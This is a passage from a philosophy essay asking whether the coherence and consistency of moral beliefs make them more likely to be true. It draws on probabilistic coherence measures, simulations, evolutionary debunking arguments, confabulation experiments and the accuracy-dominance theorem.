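Even if both assumptions hold, coherence may add nothing to consistency. If the truth of *p* makes no difference to whether consistent beliefs are also coherent, then coherence raises the probability of *p* exactly as much as consistency does. In one of Roche's numerical examples, either discovery raises the probability of *p* from 28% to 50%. In another, consistency raises it from 26% to 48%, and coherence raises it to 50%. (He chose the numbers only to show that his assumptions can hold together.)

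Roche thinks coherentists should take only a little comfort from his result. The boost need not make *p* more likely than not, and some very odd properties also raise the probability of *p*. By similar reasoning, *p* becomes more probable if we learn that the woman's beliefs are consistent and that she has a prime number of them.

Coherence can also help people use evidence from elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franz Dietrich and Luca Moretti have connected the overlap measure with indirect confirmation, in which evidence for one claim supports others. If Maria found good evidence that secret listening is wrong, it could also support her belief about diaries. But evidence against one of these beliefs could weaken the other in the same way, and Maria would still have to find the evidence.

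### Coherence as a sign of reliable sources

Olsson and Schubert have looked for a link between coherence and reliability instead of truth. In *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007), they call a measure reliability conducive if a higher score always means a higher probability that the sources are reliable. In the most basic case, the only one they considered, Shogenji's measure is reliability conducive, as are several measures that average how much the claims support one another, but a number of others are not.

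We can see why Shogenji's measure does well by going back to Olsson's two witnesses, who are each either completely reliable or guessing. As before, *h* is the prior probability of the claim they agree on, and *s* is the chance at the start that a given witness is reliable. After both have asserted the claim, the chance that a given witness is reliable is:

P(reliable | both reports) = s × [s + (1 − s)h] / [s² + (1 − s²)h]

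For any *s* between 0 and 1, the result falls as *h* rises, because guessers seldom agree on an improbable claim.

| Chance of being reliable at the start | After agreeing on one of ten suspects | After agreeing on one of two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Agreement on one of ten suspects is the better sign that the witnesses are reliable in both rows. Shogenji's measure ranks the cases correctly because it gives this agreement the higher score. The suspect's guilt, however, was more probable in the ten-suspect case only when the witnesses had an even chance of being reliable. Schubert later found that when any number of witnesses agree completely, only Shogenji's measure still ranks the cases correctly by reliability.

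But Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, also proves that no coherence measure is reliability conducive in general. The positive results come from restricted cases, such as complete agreement, whereas the beliefs in a moral outlook usually differ in content. They are more relevant to people who agree about a single moral question. In this model, however, a witness either knows the truth or guesses. If we add the possibility that the witnesses have all learned the same mistaken rule, their agreement is evidence that they are not guessing, but we may not be able to tell from it whether they share an insight or a mistake.

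### Hartmann and Trpin's random worlds

Hartmann and Trpin (2023) defend coherence in *Why Coherence Matters* with a new measure and a large set of simulations. They designed the measure to fix a fault in the overlap measure, which can give high scores to claims that count against each other. Suppose two witnesses report that Mr A and Ms B both attended a party. In one version, both guests are likely to go, but Ms B tends to avoid Mr A. In the other, both are likely to stay at home, but Ms B enjoys Mr A's company and may come if he does. The reports fit together better in the second version, but with the probabilities that Hartmann and Trpin use, the overlap score is 0.55 for the first version and 0.26 for the second.

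Their measure compares the actual overlap with the overlap that the claims would have if they were unrelated but each just as probable as before:

New measure = actual overlap / overlap if the claims were independent

A score of 1 means that the claims overlap as much as unrelated claims with the same probabilities would. The first version of the party now scores 0.93 and the second scores 4.2. Maria's verdicts about the diary and the phone calls have an overlap of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for unrelated claims, so they score 2. Tom's unrelated beliefs about diaries and refugees score 1.

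To test how well coherence separates true sets from false ones, Hartmann and Trpin wrote a program that builds artificial cases:

1. The program creates between 5 and 100 possible worlds and gives them random probabilities.
2. It creates from two to seven claims and picks at random the worlds in which each one is true. It does the same for a matching piece of evidence for each claim.
3. It picks the actual world at random from the worlds in which all the evidence is true.
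4. It keeps only cases in which each piece of evidence makes the matching claim more probable.
5. It labels the set true if every claim is true in the actual world, and false otherwise. It then calculates the set's coherence on four measures: the overlap measure, two refinements of it, and the new measure.

Hartmann and Trpin also fixed the prior probability that all the claims are true, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. This kept a measure from doing well merely by favouring sets that were already probable. They generated 100 sets for each combination of settings and repeated the whole simulation 100 times.

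They graded each measure by its "area under the curve", or AUC. Suppose we pick one true set and one false set at random. The AUC is the probability that the measure gives the true set the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and a measure that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. (The curve shows what share of the true sets and what share of the false sets score above a cut-off, as the cut-off moves from high to low.)

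All four measures beat chance, with AUCs of roughly 0.56 to 0.72 on Hartmann and Trpin's chart when averaged over all the sizes and priors, depending on the measure and the number of worlds. Even at 0.72, a measure would rank a false set above a true one more than a quarter of the time. The measures did not differ significantly on sets of two, three or four claims. On larger sets, the new measure and one of the refinements did better than the other two. That refinement takes 966 calculations for seven claims and about 1.7 billion for twenty, so the new measure is much more practical for anything as large as a moral outlook.

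Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is likely to be our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence, provided that true evidence supports the claims. They hope to persuade mild sceptics, who already grant that our beliefs have some connection with the truth, but do not expect to persuade committed ones.

### What could count as true evidence for a moral belief?

Hartmann and Trpin's simulations require true evidence for every claim. They added this requirement because fairy tales are coherent too. In their example, the true evidence that Mary lives on a farm supports the claim that she has a little lamb. The claim may still be false, since Mary may keep some other animal, but there is a sensible reason to believe it. The simulations do not show how well coherence works when some of the claims lack such evidence.

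Ordinary facts might provide this evidence in ethics. Most people think the fact that torture causes agony makes it more likely that torture is wrong, but they think so because of other moral beliefs, such as that agony is bad. Caligula accepts the same fact and thinks it makes torture more splendid, so by his own probabilities his beliefs also meet the requirement. The program assigns probabilities at random, so they have no built-in bias, whereas self-interest or upbringing may have biased people's ideas about which facts support which moral claims.

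A realist could instead treat moral intuitions as the evidence. It is true that Maria finds secret listening wrong, even if secret listening is harmless. But unless her intuition is individually credible, it doesn't support the claim that secret listening is wrong. Hartmann and Trpin's result would then depend on the same assumption Lewis made about his witnesses.

Some realists think we know certain moral truths, such as that it is wrong to hurt people for fun, without relying on coherence. These truths could serve as evidence for other moral claims. Coherence would then help us extend this knowledge, but it would not explain how we first got it.

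All these replies make the value of coherence depend on how people acquired their beliefs. Three sets of beliefs illustrate how much this matters. Alice's and Ken's sets have the prior probabilities that Bovens and Hartmann used, and Nina's consists of three beliefs that are equivalent to one another. Each set has a 5% prior probability of being entirely true, but the overlap is 1 for Nina's set, 0.11 for Alice's and 0.05 for Ken's.

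| Likelihood ratio of each belief | Nina's beliefs all true | Alice's beliefs all true | Ken's beliefs all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 61% | 65% |
| 2 | 30% | 17% | 15% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

When the ratio is 1, coherence makes no difference. When the ratio is 0.5, each person is twice as likely to hold a belief if it is false as if it is true. Nina's perfectly coherent set is then the least likely to be all true, because her beliefs are either all true or all false, and her holding them suggests that they are false. Ken's set is the least coherent and the most likely to be all true. So to decide how much weight the coherence of her moral beliefs deserves, a realist needs at least a rough idea of which row those beliefs belong in.

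## Are moral beliefs credible and independent enough for their agreement to count?

Richard Brandt, who compared coherent moral convictions to coherent fictions, thought philosophers had yet to show that moral beliefs are credible at all. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he pointed out that nobody had given a reason to expect firmly held moral beliefs to be credible. When a scientist's observations fit a theory, they support it because we have grounds for trusting observations. Brandt saw no similar grounds for trusting moral convictions. If they have no credibility of their own, agreement among independent convictions cannot give them any. Philosophers call Brandt's challenge the input objection to reflective equilibrium because it concerns the beliefs that go into the method.

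In terms of probability, Brandt's complaint is that we have no reason to put the likelihood ratio of a moral belief above 1. Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, describes a stronger objection, that we have reason to think moral intuitions are false, much as we would distrust water from a well on a nuclear waste dump. That would put the ratio below 1, and agreement among the intuitions would count against them.

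Some defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the starting judgments need not be reliable, because the method may revise every one of them. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, answers with the example of a dogmatist, who holds one moral judgment so strongly that she would give up any other belief to keep it, whatever her evidence. Fanselow would require her to keep whichever belief contributes most to overall coherence, and thinks that intuitions which survive this test owe their credibility to that contribution. This might deal with the dogmatist, but a realist can't accept it as an answer to Brandt, who wanted a reason to trust the beliefs apart from their coherence. *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*, a dissertation from 1983, concedes that the method cannot guarantee truth and defends it as the only one that leads to rational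 moral beliefs. Even if it is, Brandt could still doubt that those beliefs are true.

### Trusting moral appearances

Intuitionists think we can trust moral intuitions without first proving them reliable. *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of Huemer's book *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), starts from the principle that we may reasonably take appearances at face value unless we have reason to doubt them. Two lines of equal length can look unequal, and we reject this appearance only because measuring them gives us a stronger one. For Huemer, an intuition is how something seems when we think about it, before any reasoning. Enjoyment seems better than suffering, just as it seems impossible for an object to be completely red and completely blue at once. Anyone who demands proof that moral intuitions are reliable should demand the same for perception and memory, and nobody could give such a proof without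 relying on some unproven source.

This is a good reply to people who distrust moral intuitions merely because they can't check them by other means. But Huemer's principle is about what it is reasonable for a person to believe, and it applies to Caligula too, since torture seems good to him. It doesn't establish how much more often people have an intuition when it is true than when it is false. Huemer accepts that intuitions differ in this respect, and gives more weight to those that are stronger, simpler or more widely shared. He also accepts that we should stop trusting an intuition given good evidence that it is unreliable.

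### Learning about morality from experience

Naturalists come closer to providing what Brandt wanted, an account of how moral facts could affect moral beliefs. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd argued that goodness is a natural property. It consists of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, along with whatever helps people to enjoy these things together. People learn what meets their needs partly by experience, and societies learn by trying arrangements and seeing how they turn out. If Boyd is right, a family whose members read one another's diaries might discover something about morality when they stop confiding in each other. People would be more likely to hold beliefs corrected in this way if those beliefs were true than if they were false.

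The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes David Copp's comparison of moral sensitivity to the ability to recognise a dollar bill. Most people can reliably recognise one without knowing the economic and political facts that make it a dollar. Similarly, someone who sees a gang about to burn a cat alive may notice the pain it would suffer, conclude that burning it would be wrong, and want to stop them. Copp thinks the conclusion is justified if such reactions are reliable, whether or not the person can explain why. However, it is harder to say what corrects people who are bad at recognising wrongness, in the way that shops and banks soon correct people who are bad at recognising dollars.

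Experience can show Maria that reading a diary destroys trust, but not that wrongness consists in such effects. Victor could accept all the facts about trust and still deny that they make the act wrong. Naturalists must also consider Sharon Street's argument, discussed in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), that other communities could have used "good" for a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose use was better. Timothy Williamson replies that both communities might still be stating truths that don't depend on their minds. This reply protects realism but gives less help to someone deciding how to live. If Maria's beliefs track one property and Victor's track another, both could be reliable, and they would still disagree about what to do.

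### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution may give us reason to distrust moral intuitions. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that cared for their young, for example, left more descendants than creatures that didn't. A realist has to say how this influence relates to the moral facts, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad.

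Evolutionary influences on our moral beliefs might be unrelated to moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, in which case we would arrive only by luck. Alternatively, natural selection might have favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths because grasping them was useful. Street regards this as a scientific hypothesis, and a worse one than the hypothesis that some attitudes spread because they led to behaviour that helped our ancestors reproduce. The reproductive hypothesis is simpler because it explains these attitudes without appealing to moral truth. It also implies that we would value our children whether or not they were valuable, so the likelihood ratio of the belief that they are valuable would be close to 1. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the hypothesis that our moral attitudes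 track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail.

Natural selection gives us a reason to doubt our moral beliefs that does not apply to eyesight. Huemer (2008) explains in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that accurate beliefs about where predators are help an animal avoid them. But beliefs about what is good influence which goals the animal pursues, and the goals that help it reproduce need not be the ones worth pursuing.

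Street also denies that reflection can solve the problem. When people reflect on a moral judgment, they test it against other moral judgments. If evolution has contaminated all these judgments, people are "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". This directly challenges anyone who relies on coherence, because people make their beliefs more coherent largely by testing some against others.

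In one of his two replies, Huemer imagines a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two give the same licence plate number for the getaway car, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the number that two of them agree on is probably right. Similarly, if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, the accurate ones would tend to fit together while the rest conflicted with them and with one another.

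Coherence can help identify accurate moral beliefs if the mistaken ones have unrelated causes. Suppose someone has thirty moral intuitions, ten of them accurate. If the twenty mistaken ones have unrelated causes, the accurate ones should form the largest coherent group. But if fifteen of the mistaken ones come from a code of honour that ranks people by birth, those fifteen will form the largest coherent group.

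Huemer also replies that facts outside morality can give us reason to distrust an intuition. If someone learns that her intuition about incest comes from biological programming, she has a reason not to rely on it, though this is not evidence that incest is permissible. The known biases also skew intuitions in predictable directions, so we should be suspicious of intuitions that favour ourselves, our own society's customs, or the kinds of behaviour that would have helped our ancestors reproduce.

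The first reply depends on mistakes being scattered, while the second depends on their being biased in predictable directions. Both can succeed if there are many biases, each in a different direction. Even so, finding that no known bias explains an intuition is only weak evidence that the moral facts explain it.

### Enoch's reply

David Enoch tries to show that natural selection has pushed our moral beliefs roughly towards the truth. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä present it, his argument assumes that survival is good. Natural selection favours beliefs that help us survive, such as the beliefs that pain is bad and that we should look after our families. If survival is good, many of these beliefs will be true. Their agreement with the moral facts would then not be a coincidence, even though those facts never influenced evolution.

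An obvious objection is that Enoch uses a moral belief to defend moral beliefs, and natural selection would have given us this belief whether or not it was true. Kauppinen and Hirvelä reply that critics also need moral premises, because they can't call an influence on our beliefs morally irrelevant without assuming something about what is relevant. This is a fair reply to a critic who claims to know that evolution has led us astray, but someone who only wants a reason to trust moral beliefs could still say that Enoch hasn't given one. Caligula could argue in the same way that power is good, that his upbringing taught him to value whatever brings power, and that his upbringing therefore led him towards the truth.

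Even if we accept Enoch's argument, it makes many moral beliefs depend on one premise, that survival is good. If the premise is true, natural selection has given us many roughly true beliefs, and if it is false, many of them may be false too. Their coherence is then little evidence for the premise, because natural selection would have made them cohere whether or not survival is good.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä find the challenge from experiments on moral judgment harder to answer than the challenge from evolution. People judge the same case differently depending on how it is worded or which case they heard before it, which clearly has nothing to do with right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which professional philosophers showed such effects too, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced them.

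These influences weaken credibility but don't necessarily destroy it. Suppose someone condemns 80% of wrong acts and 20% of harmless ones, which gives her condemnations a likelihood ratio of 4. If the order of the cases settles half of her verdicts, and is as likely to push her one way as the other, she will condemn 65% of wrong acts and 35% of harmless ones. The ratio falls to about 1.9. But if ten people hear the cases in the same order, it may push them all the same way, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

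### What a common source costs

When ten people independently condemned reading the diary of someone long dead, their intuitions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, raised the probability that the act is wrong from 0.30 to 0.73. Suppose instead that all ten took their view from the same teacher, whose own intuition had a ratio of 1.2. The pupils would agree with the teacher whatever the truth was, so their ten intuitions count as one, and the probability rises only to 0.34. If they had five teachers who formed their views independently, with two pupils each, it would rise to 0.52.

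We usually don't know whether people's intuitions come from the same source. The next table gives the probability that the act is wrong when there is some chance that all ten intuitions come from a single teacher, and they are independent if they don't.

| Chance of a common source, before we ask | Probability that the act is wrong, after all ten agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
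| 100% | 0.34 |

Even a small chance that people's intuitions share a source makes their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right. Ten independent people with such weak intuitions would hardly ever all agree, so unanimity is strong evidence of a common source. If the chance of a common source was 10% to begin with, unanimity raises it to 96%.

Some disagreement can be reassuring. If seven of the ten condemned the act and three did not, they could not all be repeating one teacher. In this model, the probability that the act is wrong would be 0.44, which is higher than if all ten had agreed with a 10% chance of a common source.

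Moral beliefs often have common sources. Cloos reports Daniel Little's argument that accidents of family, religion and education strongly influence them. Huemer makes a similar point about whole societies, noting that nearly everyone in the modern West thinks slavery and infanticide are clearly wrong, but many cultures have accepted them. Millions of people who learned a belief from one culture may provide little more evidence for it than a few people would. Adding verdicts from AI systems would not help much if the systems had learned from those people's writings.

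Comparing cultures helps to rule out culture as a common source of moral beliefs, but not evolution. Parents in Norway and Peru may agree that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, but they also share ancestors who benefited from caring more about their own children. So agreement across cultures counts most when we would not expect natural selection to produce it.

People who share a source may still provide some independent evidence if they later think for themselves. Suppose the teacher's ten pupils each reconsider the lesson separately as adults, and each has a 90% chance of keeping the belief if it is true and an 85% chance if it is false. If all ten keep it, the probability that it is true rises to 0.48. Independent thought would therefore restore much of the support lost through the common source, even if it were only slightly more likely to preserve a true belief than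 a false one.

### Beliefs that adjust to one another

A person's beliefs can also lose their independence when the person adjusts them while making a decision. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked students to decide a libel case. A company had sued an investor over a critical message on an electronic bulletin board. The two sides disagreed about whether the message was true, whether it had harmed the company, and whether a bulletin board was more like a newspaper or a telephone network. When students considered such points separately, their opinions on one point had little to do with their opinions on another. By the time they reached a verdict, they tended to agree with the side they favored on every point.

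Simon, Pham, Le and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence over the Course of Decision Making*, found that students' opinions shifted in this way even before they committed to a verdict, and also when they only had to memorise or understand the case.

Students with the same information thus ended up with opposite outlooks, each coherent. Some of this adjustment may be reasonable, since someone who becomes convinced that the message was true has reason to think better of the man who wrote it. But the truth of the message has no bearing on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. Even when the adjustment is reasonable, a person should not count the resulting coherence as new evidence.

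In *Deontological Coherence* (2016), Holyoak and Derek Powell reviewed a wide range of research and argued that people judge moral questions in much the same way, adjusting their beliefs about rights, duties and facts until they fit together. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto gave people essays about whether the death penalty was right or wrong in itself. The essays didn't cover its effects, but reading them also changed people's beliefs about its costs and benefits. This is a problem for wide reflective equilibrium, which relies on background theories to correct moral judgments. If our moral judgments have already influenced our factual beliefs, those beliefs are a weaker check on them.

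People can also produce good arguments for moral views they never expressed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with twelve moral statements. The experimenters then used a sticky patch on the survey form to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the answers in place. Someone who had said that governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale might now seem to have said that this should be forbidden. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of people missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

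The effect can last. Strandberg, Sivén, Hall and colleagues (2018) used a similar trick with political questions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. The 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their opinions were still closer to the false answers than before, and the shift was larger if the experimenters had asked them to give arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

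One explanation is that many people had no settled opinion about the statements, and there is little reason to think they would defend torturing people for fun as readily. But the experiments do show that a person can coherently defend a moral belief soon after acquiring it by accident. Maria's ability to explain her verdicts so well is therefore only modest evidence that anything about privacy led her to them.

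### Which moral beliefs come closest?

Huemer most favours what he calls formal intuitions, which limit moral theories without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. One is that if a first outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Another is that two acts alike in every other respect must be alike morally. Such beliefs don't favour anyone's family or customs, and our distant ancestors probably gave them little thought, so the usual biases are unlikely to explain them. But Huemer recognises that people tend to judge abstract principles by typical cases and overlook the exceptions. Formal intuitions also settle very little, since Caligula could accept both of these and continue torturing people.

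A realist also needs credible beliefs about what is good or bad. The belief that pain is bad is a strong candidate, because everyone who has been in pain seems to have learned it separately. But natural selection would have made us hate pain whether or not it was bad, so a critic could say that all these experiences have the same source.

Concern for strangers is harder to explain that way. In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection would not have led us to believe that everyone's good matters equally. The belief is also demanding to live by, so self-interest explains it poorly. Mozi in China and Buddhist writers in India both taught impartial concern for others, apparently without borrowing from one another. If three traditions had reached this belief independently, and each was twice as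 likely to reach it if it was true as if it was false, their agreement would raise a prior probability of 0.30 to 0.77.

Nobody knows whether the ratio is really 2. The belief that we should care about everyone's good also depends on some idea of what is good for people, which natural selection may have given us. Still, the belief is more credible and more independent than most moral beliefs. Nobody has found an obvious bias that would explain it, and people seem to have reached it in more than one way.

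Maria's belief about diaries is weaker evidence, since she grew up among people who value privacy and has secrets of her own to protect. She could get better evidence by asking people from places where whole families share a room and open one another's letters. If they also thought it wrong to read a friend's diary, even when they badly wanted to know what was in it, their agreement would support her belief more than the agreement of everyone on her street.

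## Does removing contradictions make moral beliefs more accurate?

Maria may never find out what people in other countries think about diaries, but she can check her own beliefs for contradictions at any time. If she finds one, at least one of her beliefs must be false. Finding none would not prove that any of them are true, and Daoust (2020) discusses the objection that a perfectly consistent system of beliefs can be entirely false.

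Because of this asymmetry, even critics of coherentism take contradictions seriously. Olsson thinks that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising our beliefs, as Justin and Trpin (2025) note in *Coherentist Echo Chambers*. But a person who finds a contradiction in her beliefs may not know which belief is false, so she may remove the contradiction and keep the false belief.

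### The nearby child and the distant stranger

Peter Singer asks us to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. We could wade in and save the child at the cost of some muddy clothes. Many people who think about this case find that they believe three things:

1. We must save a nearby child if it costs us little.
2. We need not save a distant stranger, even if it costs us equally little.
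3. Distance makes no moral difference.

If the cases differ only in distance, the three beliefs cannot all be true, although any two of them can. But the cases may differ in other ways, for example because many other people could help the stranger.

Suppose Rosa holds all three beliefs, exactly one is false, and she has no idea which. She could remove the contradiction by replacing one belief with its denial. If she picks the false one, she will have three true beliefs. If she picks a true one, she will have two false beliefs and only one true one. A random choice picks the false belief one time in three, so the expected number of true beliefs falls from 2 to 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1, or about 1.67. The change makes her beliefs consistent, but on average fewer of them are true.

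More generally, if *p* is the chance that Rosa picks the false belief, she can expect 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* true beliefs. This is more than 2 only if *p* is greater than one half.

She could also suspend judgment. Whether this is better depends on how much she cares about avoiding error compared with believing truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a simple way to score a set of beliefs by adding *R* points for each true belief and subtracting *W* points for each false one. The table gives Rosa's expected scores for two values of *W*, with *R* set at 1.

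| What Rosa does | Expected true beliefs | Expected false beliefs | Score if W = 1 | Score if W = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reverses one at random | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | −2.33 |
| Suspends judgment on one at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Suspends judgment on all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a false belief is less than twice as bad as a true one is good, Rosa does best to keep all three beliefs despite the contradiction. If it is more than twice as bad, she does best to suspend judgment on all of them. Reversing one at random is never the best choice. But suspending judgment has a practical drawback that the scores don't measure, because someone walking past the pond has to either wade in or walk on.

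People rarely choose at random which belief to reverse. Suppose that before Rosa noticed the conflict, she would have given the first belief a probability of 0.95, the second 0.6 and the third 0.8, and that she treats them as independent. If exactly one is false, there is about a 69% chance that it is the second. Reversing that belief raises the expected number of true beliefs from 2 to 2.38. The reversed belief is roughly Singer's own conclusion, that we must help distant strangers too.

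But a critic of Singer might start by giving the second belief a probability of 0.8 and the third 0.6. By the same reasoning, the critic should reverse the third and conclude that distance matters. Both people now have consistent beliefs, and both expect to have become more accurate. If the second belief was the false one, Rosa now has three true beliefs and the critic has one. They resolved the same contradiction differently because they already disagreed about how credible each belief was. Rosa might add that the second belief is suspiciously convenient, since it saves us money. That is a good reason to examine it first, but it depends on where the belief came from, which the contradiction alone doesn't show.

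### The accuracy-dominance theorem

Rosa could instead become less confident in all three beliefs. A theorem shows that the right change of this kind is certain to make her more accurate.

The theorem concerns credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A person's credences obey the probability axioms if she gives certain truths a credence of 1 and, when two claims exclude each other, her credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of her credences in each. It follows that her credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1. The most popular measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, uses squared error:

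Inaccuracy = the sum, over all the claims, of (truth value − credence)²

The truth value is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower score is better. Let A be the claim that it is wrong to read the diary of someone long dead. The table compares three people's credences.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Inaccuracy if A is true | Inaccuracy if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
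| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A break the probability axioms because they add up to 1.2. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 obey the axioms and are more accurate whether A is true or false. Kelley (2020) states the general theorem in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*. For any finite set of claims, if someone's credences break the axioms, some other credences that obey them are more accurate in every possible case. If the credences already obey the axioms, no others are more accurate in every case. Bruno de Finetti proved this for the Brier score in 1974, and later mathematicians extended it to a large family of other accuracy scores. James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have used results of this kind to argue that rational credences must obey the axioms.

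A graph shows why the theorem holds for A and not-A. The horizontal axis is the credence in A, and the vertical axis is the credence in not-A. The perfectly accurate credences are the point (1, 0) if A is true and the point (0, 1) if it is false. The credences that obey the axioms lie on the straight line between those two points, and the Brier score is the squared distance from a person's credences to whichever endpoint is correct. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line. Moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both endpoints. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to each endpoint falls by 0.02, the square of the distance moved.

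Writers on this theorem call credences "coherent" when they obey the axioms. Coherence in this sense is much closer to consistency than to mutual support. Tom's unrelated beliefs about diaries, refugees and courage can satisfy the axioms just as well as Maria's beliefs about privacy do, so the theorem gives no advantage to beliefs that explain one another.

It also doesn't imply that everyone who obeys the axioms is more accurate than everyone who breaks them. Credences of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in not-A obey the axioms, but if A is true they are about three times as inaccurate as credences of 0.6 in each. Someone who starts with 0.6 in each is certain to become more accurate only if she moves to a credence in A between about 0.49 and 0.51 and gives the rest to not-A. If she becomes consistent by settling on A or on not-A, she may become less accurate.

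The same is true of Rosa. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in each of her three beliefs. If exactly one is false, her inaccuracy is 0.83. Lowering all three credences to 2/3 would satisfy the axioms and reduce her inaccuracy to 0.67. It would also reduce her inaccuracy if two or all three beliefs were false, so the change is certain to make her more accurate. She would also satisfy the axioms if she lowered one credence to 0.1 and left the others at 0.9. If exactly one belief is false, her inaccuracy would then be 0.03 if she picked the false belief and 1.63 if she did not, which averages 1.10 if she picks at random. The theorem supports being less sure of all three beliefs, but most people who resolve a moral contradiction give up one belief and stay sure of the others.

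Moral realists also have to be careful about which cases they count as possible. If A is a necessary truth, full confidence in A is more accurate than any other credence in every genuinely possible case, so the theorem would imply that even the slightest doubt about A is irrational. To avoid this, a realist can count every case that is possible for all the person knows, but then the theorem only guarantees an improvement that she could make without learning anything about morality.

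In practice, people seem to lose little by breaking the axioms of logic and probability theory. BSPS's *Accuracy and Coherence* points out that people have violated nearly every axiom anyone has proposed, and yet their beliefs are often accurate. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, find little evidence that such violations are harmful. However, *The wisdom of the coherent* (2024) reports that when researchers combine many people's probability judgments, they can get more accurate results by giving more weight to people who follow the axioms more closely. Those people may know more or think more carefully. In that case their consistency is a sign of accuracy, but a less careful person could not become as accurate just by making her probabilities consistent.

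### An author who expects mistakes

Some contradictions are reasonable to keep. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, since if every statement in the book is correct, the preface is wrong. Yet she seems more reasonable than an author who claims to have made no mistakes.

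Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The author can expect about three errors, and the statement in her preface that the book contains at least one is about 95% likely to be true. If she removes the contradiction by deleting that statement, she gives up a belief that is probably true and corrects none of the errors. If she withdraws all 300 claims, she loses about 297 truths to get rid of about three falsehoods, which would be worth it only if a false belief were more than 99 times as bad as a true one is good.

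The accuracy-dominance theorem does not count against the author, because her credences of 0.99 in each claim and 0.95 in the preface obey the probability axioms. Her beliefs are inconsistent only because she believes whatever she is nearly certain of, and nobody can be nearly certain that 300 such beliefs are all true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a lottery and calculates how much inconsistency is tolerable. If a true belief scores *R* and a false one scores −*W*, then *n* beliefs that can't all be true score at most (*n* − 1)*R* − *W*. For two beliefs, this is *R* − *W*, which is negative if errors are worse than truths are good. Someone who thinks errors are worse should therefore never believe two claims that exclude each other, because suspending judgment on both scores zero, which is certain to be higher. But if exactly one of a hundred lottery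 tickets will win, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, unless errors are at least 99 times as bad as truths are good.

Rosa's three beliefs are much closer to two contradictory claims than to a lottery. Under this scoring, a person should believe a claim if her credence in it is above *W*/(*R* + *W*). Because Rosa's beliefs can't all be true, her credences in them can't all be above 2/3 if they obey the axioms. She can therefore reasonably keep all three beliefs only if errors are no more than twice as bad as truths are good.

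A person with several hundred moral beliefs is in the author's position. If she is sensible, she expects some of them to be wrong. She should not use them all together as premises of a single argument, but she has no reason to give them all up or to pretend that she is infallible. A contradiction between two or three particular beliefs is much more useful to her than this general expectation of error, because it shows that at least one of those few beliefs is wrong.

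### Rejecting evidence that doesn't fit

People can also avoid contradictions by rejecting new evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, describe two examples from physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that travelled faster than light. Most physicists refused to believe the result because it conflicted with relativity, and they were right, since a badly connected fibre-optic cable had caused the error. But Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, published in 1913, relied on an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. Later physicists tended to dismiss their own, better results because they differed from Millikan's, so the mistake lasted for decades.

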